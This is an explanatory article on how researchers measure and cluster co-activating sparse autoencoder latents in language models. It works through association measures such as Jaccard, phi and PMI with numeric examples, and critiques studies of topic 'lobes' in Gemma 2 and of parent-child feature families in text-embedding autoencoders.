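# Co-activation statistics and graphs of sparse autoencoder latents

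## Sparse autoencoders and what it means for two latents to fire together

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or millions, and each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as a weekday, a programming language, or a stock legal phrase. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, mostly examine latents one at a time. But a model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and on a typical token dozens of latents are active at once. Some of them are repeatedly active together. Co-activation statistics record which ones and how often, and a co-activation graph sorts them into groups.

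Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found one such pair in an SAE for layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The SAE has a latent for each day of the week. The Friday latent fires on "Friday" whether or not the token includes a leading space, as it usually does mid-sentence. When the space is missing, latent 8838 also fires, about equally strongly. It fires with the latents for the other days in the same way. GPT-2 Small itself may represent the spaceless "Friday" as two parts, a day and a missing space, or it may use a single representation that the SAE's training split in two. The record of which latents fired looks the same in both cases.

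### What a sparse autoencoder computes

As a language model reads a token, each layer produces an activation vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small) that later layers use as input. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the model represents more features (properties of the text) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. This works because most features are absent from most tokens, so few directions interfere with each other at once.

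On that picture an activation vector $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of directions,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this token and $b$ is a constant offset. An SAE has to find the directions and the strengths without labels. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder and a decoder:

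$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{pre}.$$

The vector $z$ has one entry per latent. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a latent is active wherever its entry is positive. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the fixed direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

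The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths of all active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. The loss doesn't measure whether latents match the model's features. The hope is that the sparsest code that reconstructs the input accurately will also match those features.

SAEs differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- An L1 SAE uses the penalty above, which has the side effect of shrinking every activation towards zero.
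- A TopK SAE has no penalty: it keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- A JumpReLU SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced, learns a separate threshold for each latent, zeroes whatever falls below it, and pays a penalty for the number of active latents regardless of their strength.

### Width, L0 and firing rate

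The width of an SAE is the number of latents in its dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a one-layer model, and Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with widths up to 16 million on GPT-4.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. A TopK SAE fixes this number in advance. In a JumpReLU SAE, it varies from token to token around a target, as *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) explains. The right target is open to dispute. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that most publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, and puts the correct value for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, at around 200 to 250. If that is right, much of the co-activation research uses SAEs that are too sparse.

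A latent's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. Rates vary widely. In their 16-million-latent SAE, Gao and colleagues counted 7 percent of latents as dead, meaning they had not fired for 10 million tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, by contrast, found some latents active on more than a tenth of all tokens. These made up less than 0.06 percent of a dictionary of about 131,000, or fewer than 80 latents, but a latent that fires this often will share tokens with almost every other latent.

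Width also changes what the latents represent. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found a single one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three. One responded more to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 they found many more. This is feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a wide dictionary replace a broad latent in a narrow one. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes SAEs of different widths trained at the same place in the model so that researchers can study the effect.

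### From a table to a matrix of counts

To measure co-activation, a researcher runs text through the model and the SAE and records a 1 wherever a latent is active and a 0 elsewhere. This discards how strongly each latent activates. The researcher also has to decide what counts as active. Clarke and colleagues, for example, ignored activations below 1.5 in GPT-2 Small to reduce noise.

This example uses invented data for six tokens and four latents, enough to show the arithmetic. It is modeled on the weekday case, with an extra latent that fires in sports reports.

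| Token | Friday | Tuesday | No space | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Friday", no leading space | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Friday", leading space | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tuesday", no leading space | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Tuesday", leading space | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "score" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "of" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table, $B$, holds nine 1s over six tokens, so its L0 is 1.5. The co-activation matrix is $B^\top B$, the transpose of $B$ multiplied by $B$. Each entry is the sum of the token-by-token products of two columns. A product is 1 only where both latents are active, so the sum is the number of tokens on which both fire.

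| | Friday | Tuesday | No space | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No space | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sport | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The diagonal gives the number of tokens on which each latent fired. A row can also represent a block of tokens instead of a single token. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) used blocks of 256 tokens, so two latents co-activate if both fire anywhere in the same block.

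### The independence baseline

In the matrix, the Friday latent has a count of 1 with "no space" and a count of 1 with "sport". Those equal counts mean different things, because the sport latent fires more often and would overlap with Friday more often by luck. The usual correction is to ask what would happen if the two latents had nothing to do with each other. Their expected joint rate is then the product of their firing rates:

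$$p(i,j) = p(i)\, p(j).$$

Friday and "no space" each fire on a third of the tokens, so if they fired independently, they would fire together on 1/9 of tokens, or 0.67 tokens in six. They actually fire together on one, which is 1.5 times the expected count. Sport fires on half the tokens, so its expected joint rate with Friday is 1/6, or one token in six, which matches the observed count. Friday and Tuesday have an expected count of 0.67 but never fire together. This mutual exclusion is unsurprising because each latent responds to a different word. An association measure is a formula that condenses such departures from a baseline into one score per pair.

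With six tokens, the result depends on a single overlap, and larger samples only partly solve this problem. If two latents fire independently, each on one token in a thousand, they will share two tokens on average in a sample of two million, about the size of one that Clarke and colleagues used. They will share five or more about one time in twenty. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains 134 million pairs, so a researcher who took five shared tokens as proof of a link could accept millions of false links.

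The type of SAE also shifts the baseline slightly. Suppose a TopK SAE allows 32 active latents per token and all latents fire equally often. Once one latent has fired, only 31 others can fire on the same token, so the average pair co-activates about 3 percent less often than independence predicts, even if no pair is related. A JumpReLU SAE can shift the baseline the other way. If some tokens activate many more latents than others, those tokens raise the co-activation counts of many unrelated pairs.

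### From a matrix to a graph

In a co-activation graph, each latent is a node, and an edge joins two latents whose score passes some threshold. If the threshold in the invented example is "more often than independence predicts", edges link "no space" to Friday and to Tuesday, and sport has no edges. The three linked latents form a hub and spoke, a cluster in which one latent is linked to all the others while the others are rarely linked to one another. If the threshold were "at least one shared token", the graph would connect all four latents.

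The simplest way to group the nodes of a graph is by connected components. A node's component contains every node that can be reached from it through a chain of edges. Clarke and colleagues grouped latents this way, removing weak edges until the graph split into small pieces. The threshold for removing edges is the method's only setting, but a single accidental edge between two large groups merges them. Two latents can also share a component without ever firing together, as Friday and Tuesday do above.

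Community detection instead looks for sets of nodes that are densely linked inside and thinly linked to the rest, and it can divide a component that hangs together by a few edges. The Louvain and Leiden algorithms do this by searching for the division with the highest modularity,

$$Q \propto \sum_{\text{pairs } i,j \text{ in one community}} \left( w_{ij} - \gamma \frac{k_i k_j}{2m} \right),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total weight of the edges at $i$, and $m$ is the total weight in the graph. The fraction is the weight that a random graph with the same totals would put between the two nodes. The resolution $\gamma$ is the researcher's choice: a higher value tends to give more and smaller communities.

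The resolution setting can change how many communities are found. *ISBC* (2026), which compresses text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) into short binary codes, applies Leiden to a graph of bits with only 43 edges. It finds two communities at a resolution of 0.5, three at 0.75 and 1.25, and four at 1.5. Results can also vary between runs, because Leiden and Louvain start from random orderings. For a graph of neurons, *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) ran Louvain 100 times with different random seeds and kept the division with the highest modularity. The claim that a dictionary "contains 300 clusters" is therefore nearly meaningless without the threshold and settings used.

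### Why latents might fire together

If the statistics are sound and a group of latents co-activates far above the baseline, one reading is that the model encodes the concept as a combination of directions. For example, seven weekdays, each with or without a leading space, make fourteen cases. A local code would give each case its own direction, while a compositional code would use seven directions for the days and one for the missing space, and add them together when needed. Clarke and colleagues lean towards the compositional reading for the weekday cluster. They argue that sparsity pushes an SAE towards the local code, which needs only one latent for each token, so finding a combination despite that pressure is some evidence that the model itself uses a compositional code.

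The other reading is that the SAE divided one feature among several latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes how this could happen by treating training as the division of a fixed number of latents among features. An SAE with $N$ latents assigns $n_i$ of them to feature $i$, and the best assignment minimises $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$, where $p_i$ is how often the feature occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the error that remains when $n_i$ latents reconstruct it. A common feature with a complicated shape can then take up many latents, even though it is a single feature in the model.

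Splitting a feature across several latents does not always make them fire together. The usual sparsity penalties are at least as high for two active latents as for one, so an SAE with latents to spare will tend to split a feature into pieces that fire on different inputs. Co-activation is more likely when the feature has several dimensions and no single direction can reproduce it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes one such case, in which a fixed set of latents spans a concept's whole curved surface and fires together across inputs. Co-activation is also more likely when the dictionary is narrow. Eight shared latents can cover the fourteen weekday cases, and an SAE with too few latents may learn those eight regardless of what the model does. Limited width therefore favors shared latents that fire together, which weakens the argument from sparsity.

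If a group of latents that fire together disappears in a wider SAE, that doesn't settle whether the model combines separate features or has a single feature that the smaller SAE could only approximate. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a small dictionary with one latent for "red" and one for "circle", where a larger dictionary could have a latent for "red circle". If the two latents stop firing together in the larger dictionary, the model may have had a distinct red-circle feature all along. Bricken and colleagues similarly conjecture that, in feature splitting generally, the finely split latents are closer to the model's real features and the broad ones are summaries. But the same result would appear if the model represents a red circle by adding separate red and circle features, and the wider SAE used a spare latent for this frequent combination because activating one latent is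 sparser than activating two.

A third possibility, which requires nothing special about the model or the SAE, is that two separate topics may simply appear together in text. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) names mixtures of concepts and correlations between concepts as the common sources of high co-occurrence. When Li and colleagues split a Gemma-2-2b dictionary into two groups by co-activation within blocks, one group was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Latents for closing brackets and variable names could land in the first group because programmers use both, without forming any joint concept. Counting co-activation on single tokens removes only some of this overlap, because many latents track the surrounding context. For example, a latent for legal writing and a latent for the word "court" will repeatedly be active on the same token.

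## Topic-sized groups of latents in Gemma 2, and five ways to score association

Before clustering latents, a researcher has to choose a formula for scoring the association between two latents, and the length of text within which two firings count as "together". Both choices affect how much of the result reflects shared topics. Li and colleagues compared five formulas on a dictionary for Gemma-2-2b, using blocks of 256 tokens, in a study first circulated in 2024 and published in *Entropy* in March 2025. The groups they found are huge and follow the type of document, so the study shows what co-activation looks like when topic dominates.

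### Scoring a pair from four counts

For any two latents, each token falls into one of four categories: both fire ($n_{11}$), only the first fires ($n_{10}$), only the second fires ($n_{01}$), or neither fires ($n_{00}$). Suppose that in a sample of $N = 10{,}000$ tokens, latent A fires on 200, latent B fires on 100, and both fire on 80.

| | B active | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 80 | 120 | 200 |
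| A silent | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A dense latent, C, fires on 6,000 tokens and shares 60 of them with B. C is active on 60 percent of all tokens, so it would be expected to fire on 60 of B's 100 tokens by chance, which means B and C are not associated.

The table below gives the five measures that Li and colleagues compared, plus pointwise mutual information (PMI), a standard score in research on which words occur together.

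| Measure | Formula | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | $\dfrac{n_{11}+n_{00}}{N}$ | 0.986 | 0.40 |
| Jaccard | $\dfrac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}}$ | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Dice | $\dfrac{2n_{11}}{2n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}}$ | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Overlap | $\dfrac{n_{11}}{\min(n_{11}+n_{10},\; n_{11}+n_{01})}$ | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Phi | $\dfrac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$ | 0.56 | 0 |
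| PMI | $\log_2 \dfrac{N\,n_{11}}{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{11}+n_{01})}$ | 5.3 | 0 |

Simple matching is nearly useless for sparse latents. Almost all of the 0.986 score comes from the 9,780 tokens on which neither latent fires, and the score would still be 0.97 if A and B had never fired together.

Jaccard and Dice ignore tokens on which neither latent fires. Dice equals $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard score, so the two measures always rank pairs in the same order, and any threshold on one has an exact equivalent on the other. They can produce different groups only if the grouping method uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

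The overlap coefficient divides by the count of the rarer latent, so 0.80 means that A is active on 80 percent of B's tokens. This suits nested pairs. If a Friday latent fired only where a general weekday latent also fired, the overlap would be 1, however common the weekday latent was. The drawback is that a latent that fires on 60 percent of tokens will score about 0.60 with every unrelated rarer latent, as in the case of B and C. A graph with a threshold of 0.5 would link it to most of the dictionary.

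One remedy is to remove dense latents beforehand. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only latents that fire on at most 1 percent of tokens, on the grounds that the rest are too generic to interpret. That rule would remove C, but it would also remove A, which fires on 2 percent of tokens and has a strong link to B.

Phi avoids the problem by subtracting the rate at which the latents would fire together if they were independent. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two columns of 0s and 1s, and its numerator is zero exactly when the latents are independent. But its maximum depends on the firing rates. Even if B never fired without A, phi would reach only 0.70, because A would still fire 100 times without B. If a latent that fires on 0.1 percent of tokens does so only when one that fires on 10 percent is also active,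 phi is still below 0.1. Phi is also poor at detecting mutual exclusion between rare latents. If A and B never fired together, it would be −0.014, which is hard to tell from no relationship.

PMI is the logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count. A and B share 80 tokens and would share 2 by chance, so the ratio is 40 and the PMI is 5.3. *Band-based similarity indices for gene expression classification and clustering* notes that ecologists use the ratio itself as a similarity index, called the Forbes coefficient. PMI's weakness is that small counts can produce large ratios. Suppose two latents each fire ten times in 10,000 tokens and share a single token. Their overlap is 100 times the expected value, which gives a PMI of 6.6, higher than that of A and B. Phi for the same pair is only 0.10.

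### What a Jaccard score of 0.6 means

Ecologists encountered the problem with Jaccard well before interpretability researchers did, because they often study which species live in the same places. In *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022) showed that Jaccard, Dice and overlap (which they call Simpson) all depend on how common each species is. They reanalysed published data with an index that does not, and drew very different biological conclusions. A follow-up on *CooccurrenceAffinity*, software for the new index, points out that the same Jaccard value, such as 0.6, can indicate either a strong positive or a strong negative association.

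Jaccard can give the same score to a pair of latents that fire together far more often than chance predicts and a pair that fire together less often. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, two latents that fire on 100 tokens each and share 75 have a Jaccard score of 0.6, and they fire together 75 times as often as chance predicts. Two latents that fire on 8,000 tokens each must share at least 6,000. If they share exactly 6,000, their Jaccard score is also 0.6, even though they overlap as little as possible and their phi is −0.25.

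A Jaccard score therefore needs a baseline for each pair. *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* criticises the usual practice of treating 0.33 as the chance value, because that value is right only if each species occupies half the sites. For A and B the chance value is 0.007, so their score of 0.36 is high. When all the latents are rare, the chance value stays close to zero and a fixed Jaccard threshold does little harm. A fixed threshold becomes misleading when the data include dense latents, or when the unit of text is long enough to make ordinary latents common.

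All six formulas use only data from the two latents being scored. Two latents whose activations both follow a third's will therefore score well on every measure that detects association. Only a method that adjusts for the other latents, such as partial correlation, can distinguish them from a directly linked pair.

### The lobes in layer 12

Li and colleagues ran up to 1,024 tokens from each of 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b. The documents came from The Pile, a large public collection of text from many labelled sources. The SAE, from the Gemma Scope collection, reads the layer 12 residual stream (the running activation vector that each layer adds to) and has about 16,000 latents and an average L0 of 41. The researchers split each document into at most four blocks, giving at most 200,000 in total, and counted a latent as firing in a block if its activation rose above 1 anywhere in it.

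They then scored every pair and grouped the latents by spectral clustering. This method treats the scores as the edge weights of a graph, held in a matrix $W$, and forms

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the total edge weight at each latent. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues change little between strongly linked latents. Their entries therefore give each latent a short list of coordinates in which linked latents lie close together, and an ordinary clustering algorithm can divide the latents from there.

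The researcher chooses the number of groups, $k$, and every latent included in the analysis is assigned to one of them. The number of groups is therefore not a discovery, but which latents are grouped together could be. Li and colleagues call these groups lobes, after the regions of a brain.

With $k = 2$, the dictionary split into two groups of roughly equal size, the code-and-mathematics group and the English group. With $k = 3$, the English group split in two. One part was more active on short messages and dialogue, such as chat comments and parliamentary proceedings, and the other was more active on scientific papers.

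These labels come from the documents, not from reading the latents. Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents from The Pile through the model and recorded, for each block, which lobe had the largest share of its latents firing. They then counted how often each lobe ranked first within each type of document. A lobe can rank first in a block by a small margin, and the label describes an average over thousands of latents. Each lobe in the two-way split has about 8,000 latents, so the "code and mathematics" lobe surely contains many that a person would never describe that way.

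### Do latents that fire together also point the same way?

The study's main claim is about geometry. The co-occurrence counts contain no information about the latents' decoder directions, the columns of $W_{dec}$. Li and colleagues asked whether latents in the same lobe nevertheless have similar directions. Their null hypothesis was that each lobe's latents are spread evenly through the space.

In one test, they clustered the latents again using only the cosine similarity between decoder directions, and compared the two groupings by adjusted mutual information. This score is 1 if the groupings are identical and averages 0 if they agree no better than chance. In the other test, they trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 80 percent of the latents to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. They then measured balanced accuracy, which gives each lobe equal weight, on the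 rest.

The null model for the mutual information test shuffled the labels of the direction-based grouping, and the one for the classifier test replaced the decoder directions with random unit vectors. The real lobes scored 954 standard deviations above the shuffled labels and 74 above the random directions.

Those numbers rule out luck, but we can learn little from them about how closely the two groupings agree. The standard deviation measures how much the score varies under the null model, which is very little with 16,000 latents. In an idealised case with 16,384 latents and two equal lobes, shuffling would move the adjusted mutual information by only about 0.00006 around zero, so a score of 0.06 would be 954 standard deviations out. Two groupings with that score would match on about 64 percent of latents, against 50 percent by chance. Li and colleagues may well have found closer agreement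 than this, but a result of 954 standard deviations doesn't require it.

Some agreement is also expected simply because latents with similar directions tend to respond to similar vectors. A latent fires when the activation vector lies far enough along its encoder direction, and a latent's encoder and decoder directions usually resemble each other. An appendix to Li and colleagues' study is consistent with this: latents with closer directions had higher phi scores, though the pattern was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12.

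Feature splitting could also contribute. Suppose an SAE divides one feature for programming code among fifty latents. Their directions would be similar, since all fifty reconstruct parts of the same thing. They would seldom fire on the same token, but they could fire on different tokens of the same block. They would then share a lobe and point roughly the same way, even though the model had not combined anything. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not explained why the structure forms. Their tests show that co-occurrence and direction are related in this dictionary, but were not designed to separate the model's own organisation from the SAE's.

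### Blocks, sentences and tokens

The length of the block has a lot to do with why the lobes look like topics. An average L0 of 41 in a dictionary of 16,384 means that a typical latent fires on 0.25 percent of tokens. If those firings were scattered evenly, the latent would appear in

$$1 - (1 - 0.0025)^{256} \approx 47\%$$

of blocks. Real latents fire in bursts, and the activation threshold removes weak firings, so the true share is lower. Still, a latent that is rare on tokens can be common on blocks, and one that fires on 5 percent of tokens will appear in nearly all of them and carry almost no information.

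Counting over a longer unit of text can turn a negative association into a positive one. The Friday and Tuesday latents never share a token, but timetables and news reports often mention several weekdays. If each latent appeared in 50 of 1,000 blocks and both appeared in 30, they would share 12 times the 2.5 blocks expected by chance, with a phi of 0.58. Both counts are valid, but they measure different relationships. Sharing a block means that the two days come up in the same kind of text, while sharing a token, as the Friday latent does with the latent for a missing space, is closer to jointly describing one thing.

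In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped latents from all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B into 270 "parcels". They fed the model questions and answers from benchmark datasets and averaged each latent's activation over each sentence of the answer. They then clustered the latents by cosine similarity, with a small penalty for placing a latent far from the layers where the rest of its parcel lies.

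Cosine similarity has no built-in correction for chance: two unrelated latents that each fire on 60 percent of sentences, always at the same strength, have a cosine of 0.6. Sun and colleagues deal with this by screening. They compute a selectivity index for each latent,

$$G = 1 - \frac{(\text{mean of } |x|)^2}{\text{mean of } x^2},$$

where $x$ is the latent's activation across sentences, and they drop the less selective latents. For a latent that is either off or on at a fixed strength, $G$ is simply 1 minus its firing rate, so the index removes broad latents. Another screen removes Gemma latents that are active on fewer than 3 percent of sentences. Between them, the screens leave latents of middling frequency, and a latent for one particular city or one legal phrase probably has little chance of getting through.

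The parcels are much narrower in scope than the lobes, and each is coherent in meaning. The texts that most activate a parcel had an average similarity of 0.638 to one another and 0.433 to those of other parcels. Interventions on parcels also shifted the model's output in the direction their labels predicted. The choice of 270 parcels was partly a matter of judgment. Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of ten up to 300 and picked the number with the best combined score. A language model's ratings of the parcel descriptions made up 30 percent of that score, and how little the descriptions repeated one another made up another 30 percent. The choice of text probably also had a large influence on the groups in both studies. Li and colleagues found groups that match the document types in The Pile, and Sun and colleagues found groups that resemble the tasks in their benchmarks. For example,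 the parcel labelled "Contradiction Analysis" responds when a premise refutes a hypothesis, as in a familiar type of benchmark question.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) groups latents using whole prompts and responses, which are larger units still, to find out what a dataset of preferred and rejected answers would teach a model. In part of the analysis, a latent counts as present in a response only if it fires on more than 1 percent of the tokens, because a single firing in a long answer means little. In a 256-token block, that rule would require at least three firings, whereas Li and colleagues required one. SAEs trained on text embeddings, as in *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, receive one vector for each text, so their latents describe whole documents and no smaller unit is available.

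### Why phi's win does not carry over to small clusters

Of the five measures Li and colleagues compared, phi gave the best match between lobes and decoder directions, by both mutual information and classifier accuracy. This is reasonable, since phi corrects for chance and many of the latents are common. Its advantage was limited, though, because all five measures, including simple matching, found the code-and-mathematics lobe. Splitting the dictionary into two or three lobes uses the scores of every pair of latents, so errors in individual scores can cancel out.

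A small cluster depends on a handful of the highest-scoring pairs, so an error in a single edge can decide whether a five-latent cluster exists. The formulas also disagree most on these pairs. Overlap makes dense latents hubs in the graph, PMI gives high scores to pairs that share only one or two tokens, and phi lowers the score when a specific latent is nested inside a broad one.

The ranking criterion is also wrong for this purpose. Li and colleagues ranked the measures by how well the resulting groups match decoder directions, so a formula scores well if it joins latents that point the same way. If a model composes a concept from separate parts, there is no reason for those parts to have similar directions. The Friday latent and the missing-space latent contribute different information. A formula that reliably joined them would not score higher on this test and might score lower, whereas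 joining near-duplicates from a split feature would raise its score.

Researchers have not settled on one measure since. Clarke and colleagues build their small clusters from Jaccard scores on single tokens, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compares measures again on a Llama model. Whichever measure researchers choose, they also need a minimum count, because two latents that each fire once in 10,000 tokens, on the same token, get the highest possible score on all six measures.

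## Parent and child latents in autoencoders trained on text embeddings

Jaccard, phi and PMI each give a pair of latents one score, whichever latent comes first. That suits nested topics badly, because a nested relationship runs in one direction. Suppose a machine learning latent is active on 1,000 documents, a latent for transformers (the neural network design behind most language models) is active on 100, and both are active on 95. Nearly every transformer document is also a machine learning document, but few machine learning documents are about transformers. Two conditional probabilities express this:

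$$P(\text{parent} \mid \text{child}) = \frac{95}{100} = 0.95, \qquad P(\text{child} \mid \text{parent}) = \frac{95}{1000} = 0.095.$$

The Jaccard score is 95/1,005, or 0.09. If the nesting were perfect, with all 100 transformer documents activating the machine learning latent, the score would still be only 0.10, so a Jaccard threshold of 0.2 would remove the pair in either case.

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used conditional probabilities of this kind to sort latents into "feature families", each with a broad parent and several narrower children. They trained separate TopK SAEs for each of two fields, using embeddings of abstracts from 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers. An OpenAI model produced one embedding for each abstract, so two latents co-activate when an abstract involves both their topics,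 even in different sentences.

### Building a family

The procedure has six steps:

1. Keep only the latents that have a reliable description. GPT-4o labels each latent after reading the five abstracts that activate it most and some that don't activate it. GPT-4o-mini then uses the label to predict whether the latent is active on six abstracts, three of which activate it. A latent stays if the predictions reach 0.8 on both F1, which penalises false alarms and misses, and the Pearson correlation with the true activations.
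2. For each remaining pair, count the abstracts on which both latents are active.
3. Divide the count for latents $i$ and $j$ by the number of abstracts that activate $i$. The result is $P(j \mid i)$.
4. Discard values below 0.1.
5. Build a maximum spanning tree. One way is to go through the edges from heaviest to lightest and keep each one unless it would close a loop.
6. Point each edge from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. A family starts at a latent with no incoming edge and includes everything that the arrows lead to.

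O'Neill and colleagues then removed the parents and rebuilt the tree to find smaller families underneath, for three rounds in all. They also removed near-duplicate families, whose members overlapped with a Jaccard score above 0.6.

Step 3 produces two values for each pair, but a spanning tree needs one weight, and the published formula doesn't specify which to use. The larger value is the natural choice, because the smaller value in the transformer example, 0.095, would fall below the threshold. The larger value also equals the overlap coefficient.

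### What the families contain

The results below are medians over families, except in the last column. GPT-4o wrote one description for each family, and the F1 and Pearson scores measure how well that description predicts which abstracts activate the family. A "clean" family scores at least 0.8 on both.

| Abstracts | Active latents ($k$) | Width | Family size | F1 | Pearson | Parent-child ratio | Latents in clean families |
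|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 16 | 3,072 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 10.99 | 36% |
| Astrophysics | 32 | 6,144 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 11.75 | 31% |
| Astrophysics | 64 | 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 6.87 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 16 | 3,072 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 2.44 | 23% |
| Machine learning | 32 | 6,144 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 3.50 | 30% |
| Machine learning | 64 | 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 41% |

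Families are small, and most latents are outside the clean ones. Every latent that entered the procedure had a Pearson score of at least 0.8 by itself, but the median family scores below 0.8 in all six dictionaries, so sharing a description evidently lowers the score considerably. O'Neill and colleagues call the low-scoring families mostly spurious.

The "Machine Learning" family in the largest astrophysics dictionary includes latents for deep learning, generative adversarial networks, transformers, artificial neural networks, artificial intelligence, automation, Gaussian processes and regression analysis. The grouping is sensible, but it is more like a list of methods that astronomers borrow than a strict hierarchy.

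O'Neill and colleagues looked for the closest match to each of these latents in the machine learning dictionary, by decoder direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.59, and replacing the astrophysics labels with the matches' labels lowered the Pearson score by only 0.07 on average. So the individual topics probably come from the embedding model and not just from one corpus. The grouping might not recur, though, because a machine learning parent would be of little use for telling papers apart in a corpus where every paper is about machine learning. The match with the closest direction was the worst in meaning. "Automation and Machine Learning" had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with its match, but using the match's label lowered its Pearson score by 0.47.

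### The pattern in the co-activation matrix

If families are real, O'Neill and colleagues argue, reordering the co-activation matrix by family should reveal blocks along the diagonal that are mostly empty inside. Each child shares many documents with the parent and few with the other children. The workshop version of the study, *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, calls this a "sparse block diagonal". With three children like the transformer latent, a block could look like this:

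| | Child 1 | Child 2 | Child 3 | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child 1 | 100 | 9 | 9 | 95 |
| Child 2 | 9 | 100 | 9 | 95 |
| Child 3 | 9 | 9 | 100 | 95 |
| Parent | 95 | 95 | 95 | 1,000 |

The parent-child ratio in the results is the average count a child shares with the parent divided by the average count two children share. Here it is 95/9, or about 10.5, close to the medians for the two smaller astrophysics dictionaries.

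But the 9s in this matrix are what we would expect by chance. If two children each have 95 documents scattered at random among the parent's 1,000, they will share about 95 × 95 / 1,000, or nine. We would therefore expect a ratio near 10 if parents are about ten times as frequent as their children and the children occur independently among the parent's documents. The children would have to share fewer documents than chance predicts to show that they are alternatives, like the days of the week.

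The spanning tree also raises the ratio. It drops the weakest edge of any loop, so two latents can become siblings only if the link between them is no stronger than either one's link to the parent. When the edge weight is the larger conditional probability, the ratio for a parent and its direct children can't fall below 1. The median in the largest machine learning dictionary is 1.22, only slightly above this minimum. Children in that dictionary share almost as many abstracts with one another as with their parent, which is a poor match for the predicted pattern, even though the dictionary has the largest share of latents in clean families.

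O'Neill and colleagues also found that co-activation counts were 1.78 to 8.35 times as high inside the blocks as outside them. Some excess is inevitable because they used the same counts to define the blocks. When they weighted co-activations by strength, the inside-to-outside ratio for the smallest machine learning dictionary was 0.89, so its blocks were no denser than their surroundings.

### What the spanning tree imposes

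A maximum spanning tree has no loops, whatever the data. If the latents fired independently and differed only in frequency, the share of a rare latent's documents that also activate a common latent would equal the common latent's firing rate. The heaviest edge from every other latent would then lead to the most frequent one in the dictionary, and the tree would be a hub and spoke even though the latents were unrelated.

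The 0.1 threshold prevents most of this. The average latent in these dictionaries fires on 0.5 to 0.7 percent of abstracts, so two typical latents must fire together at least 14 times as often as chance predicts to pass. A latent that fires on more than 10 percent of abstracts would still pass with almost every other latent. A good control would shuffle each latent's activations across documents, which preserves its firing rate, and run the same six steps.

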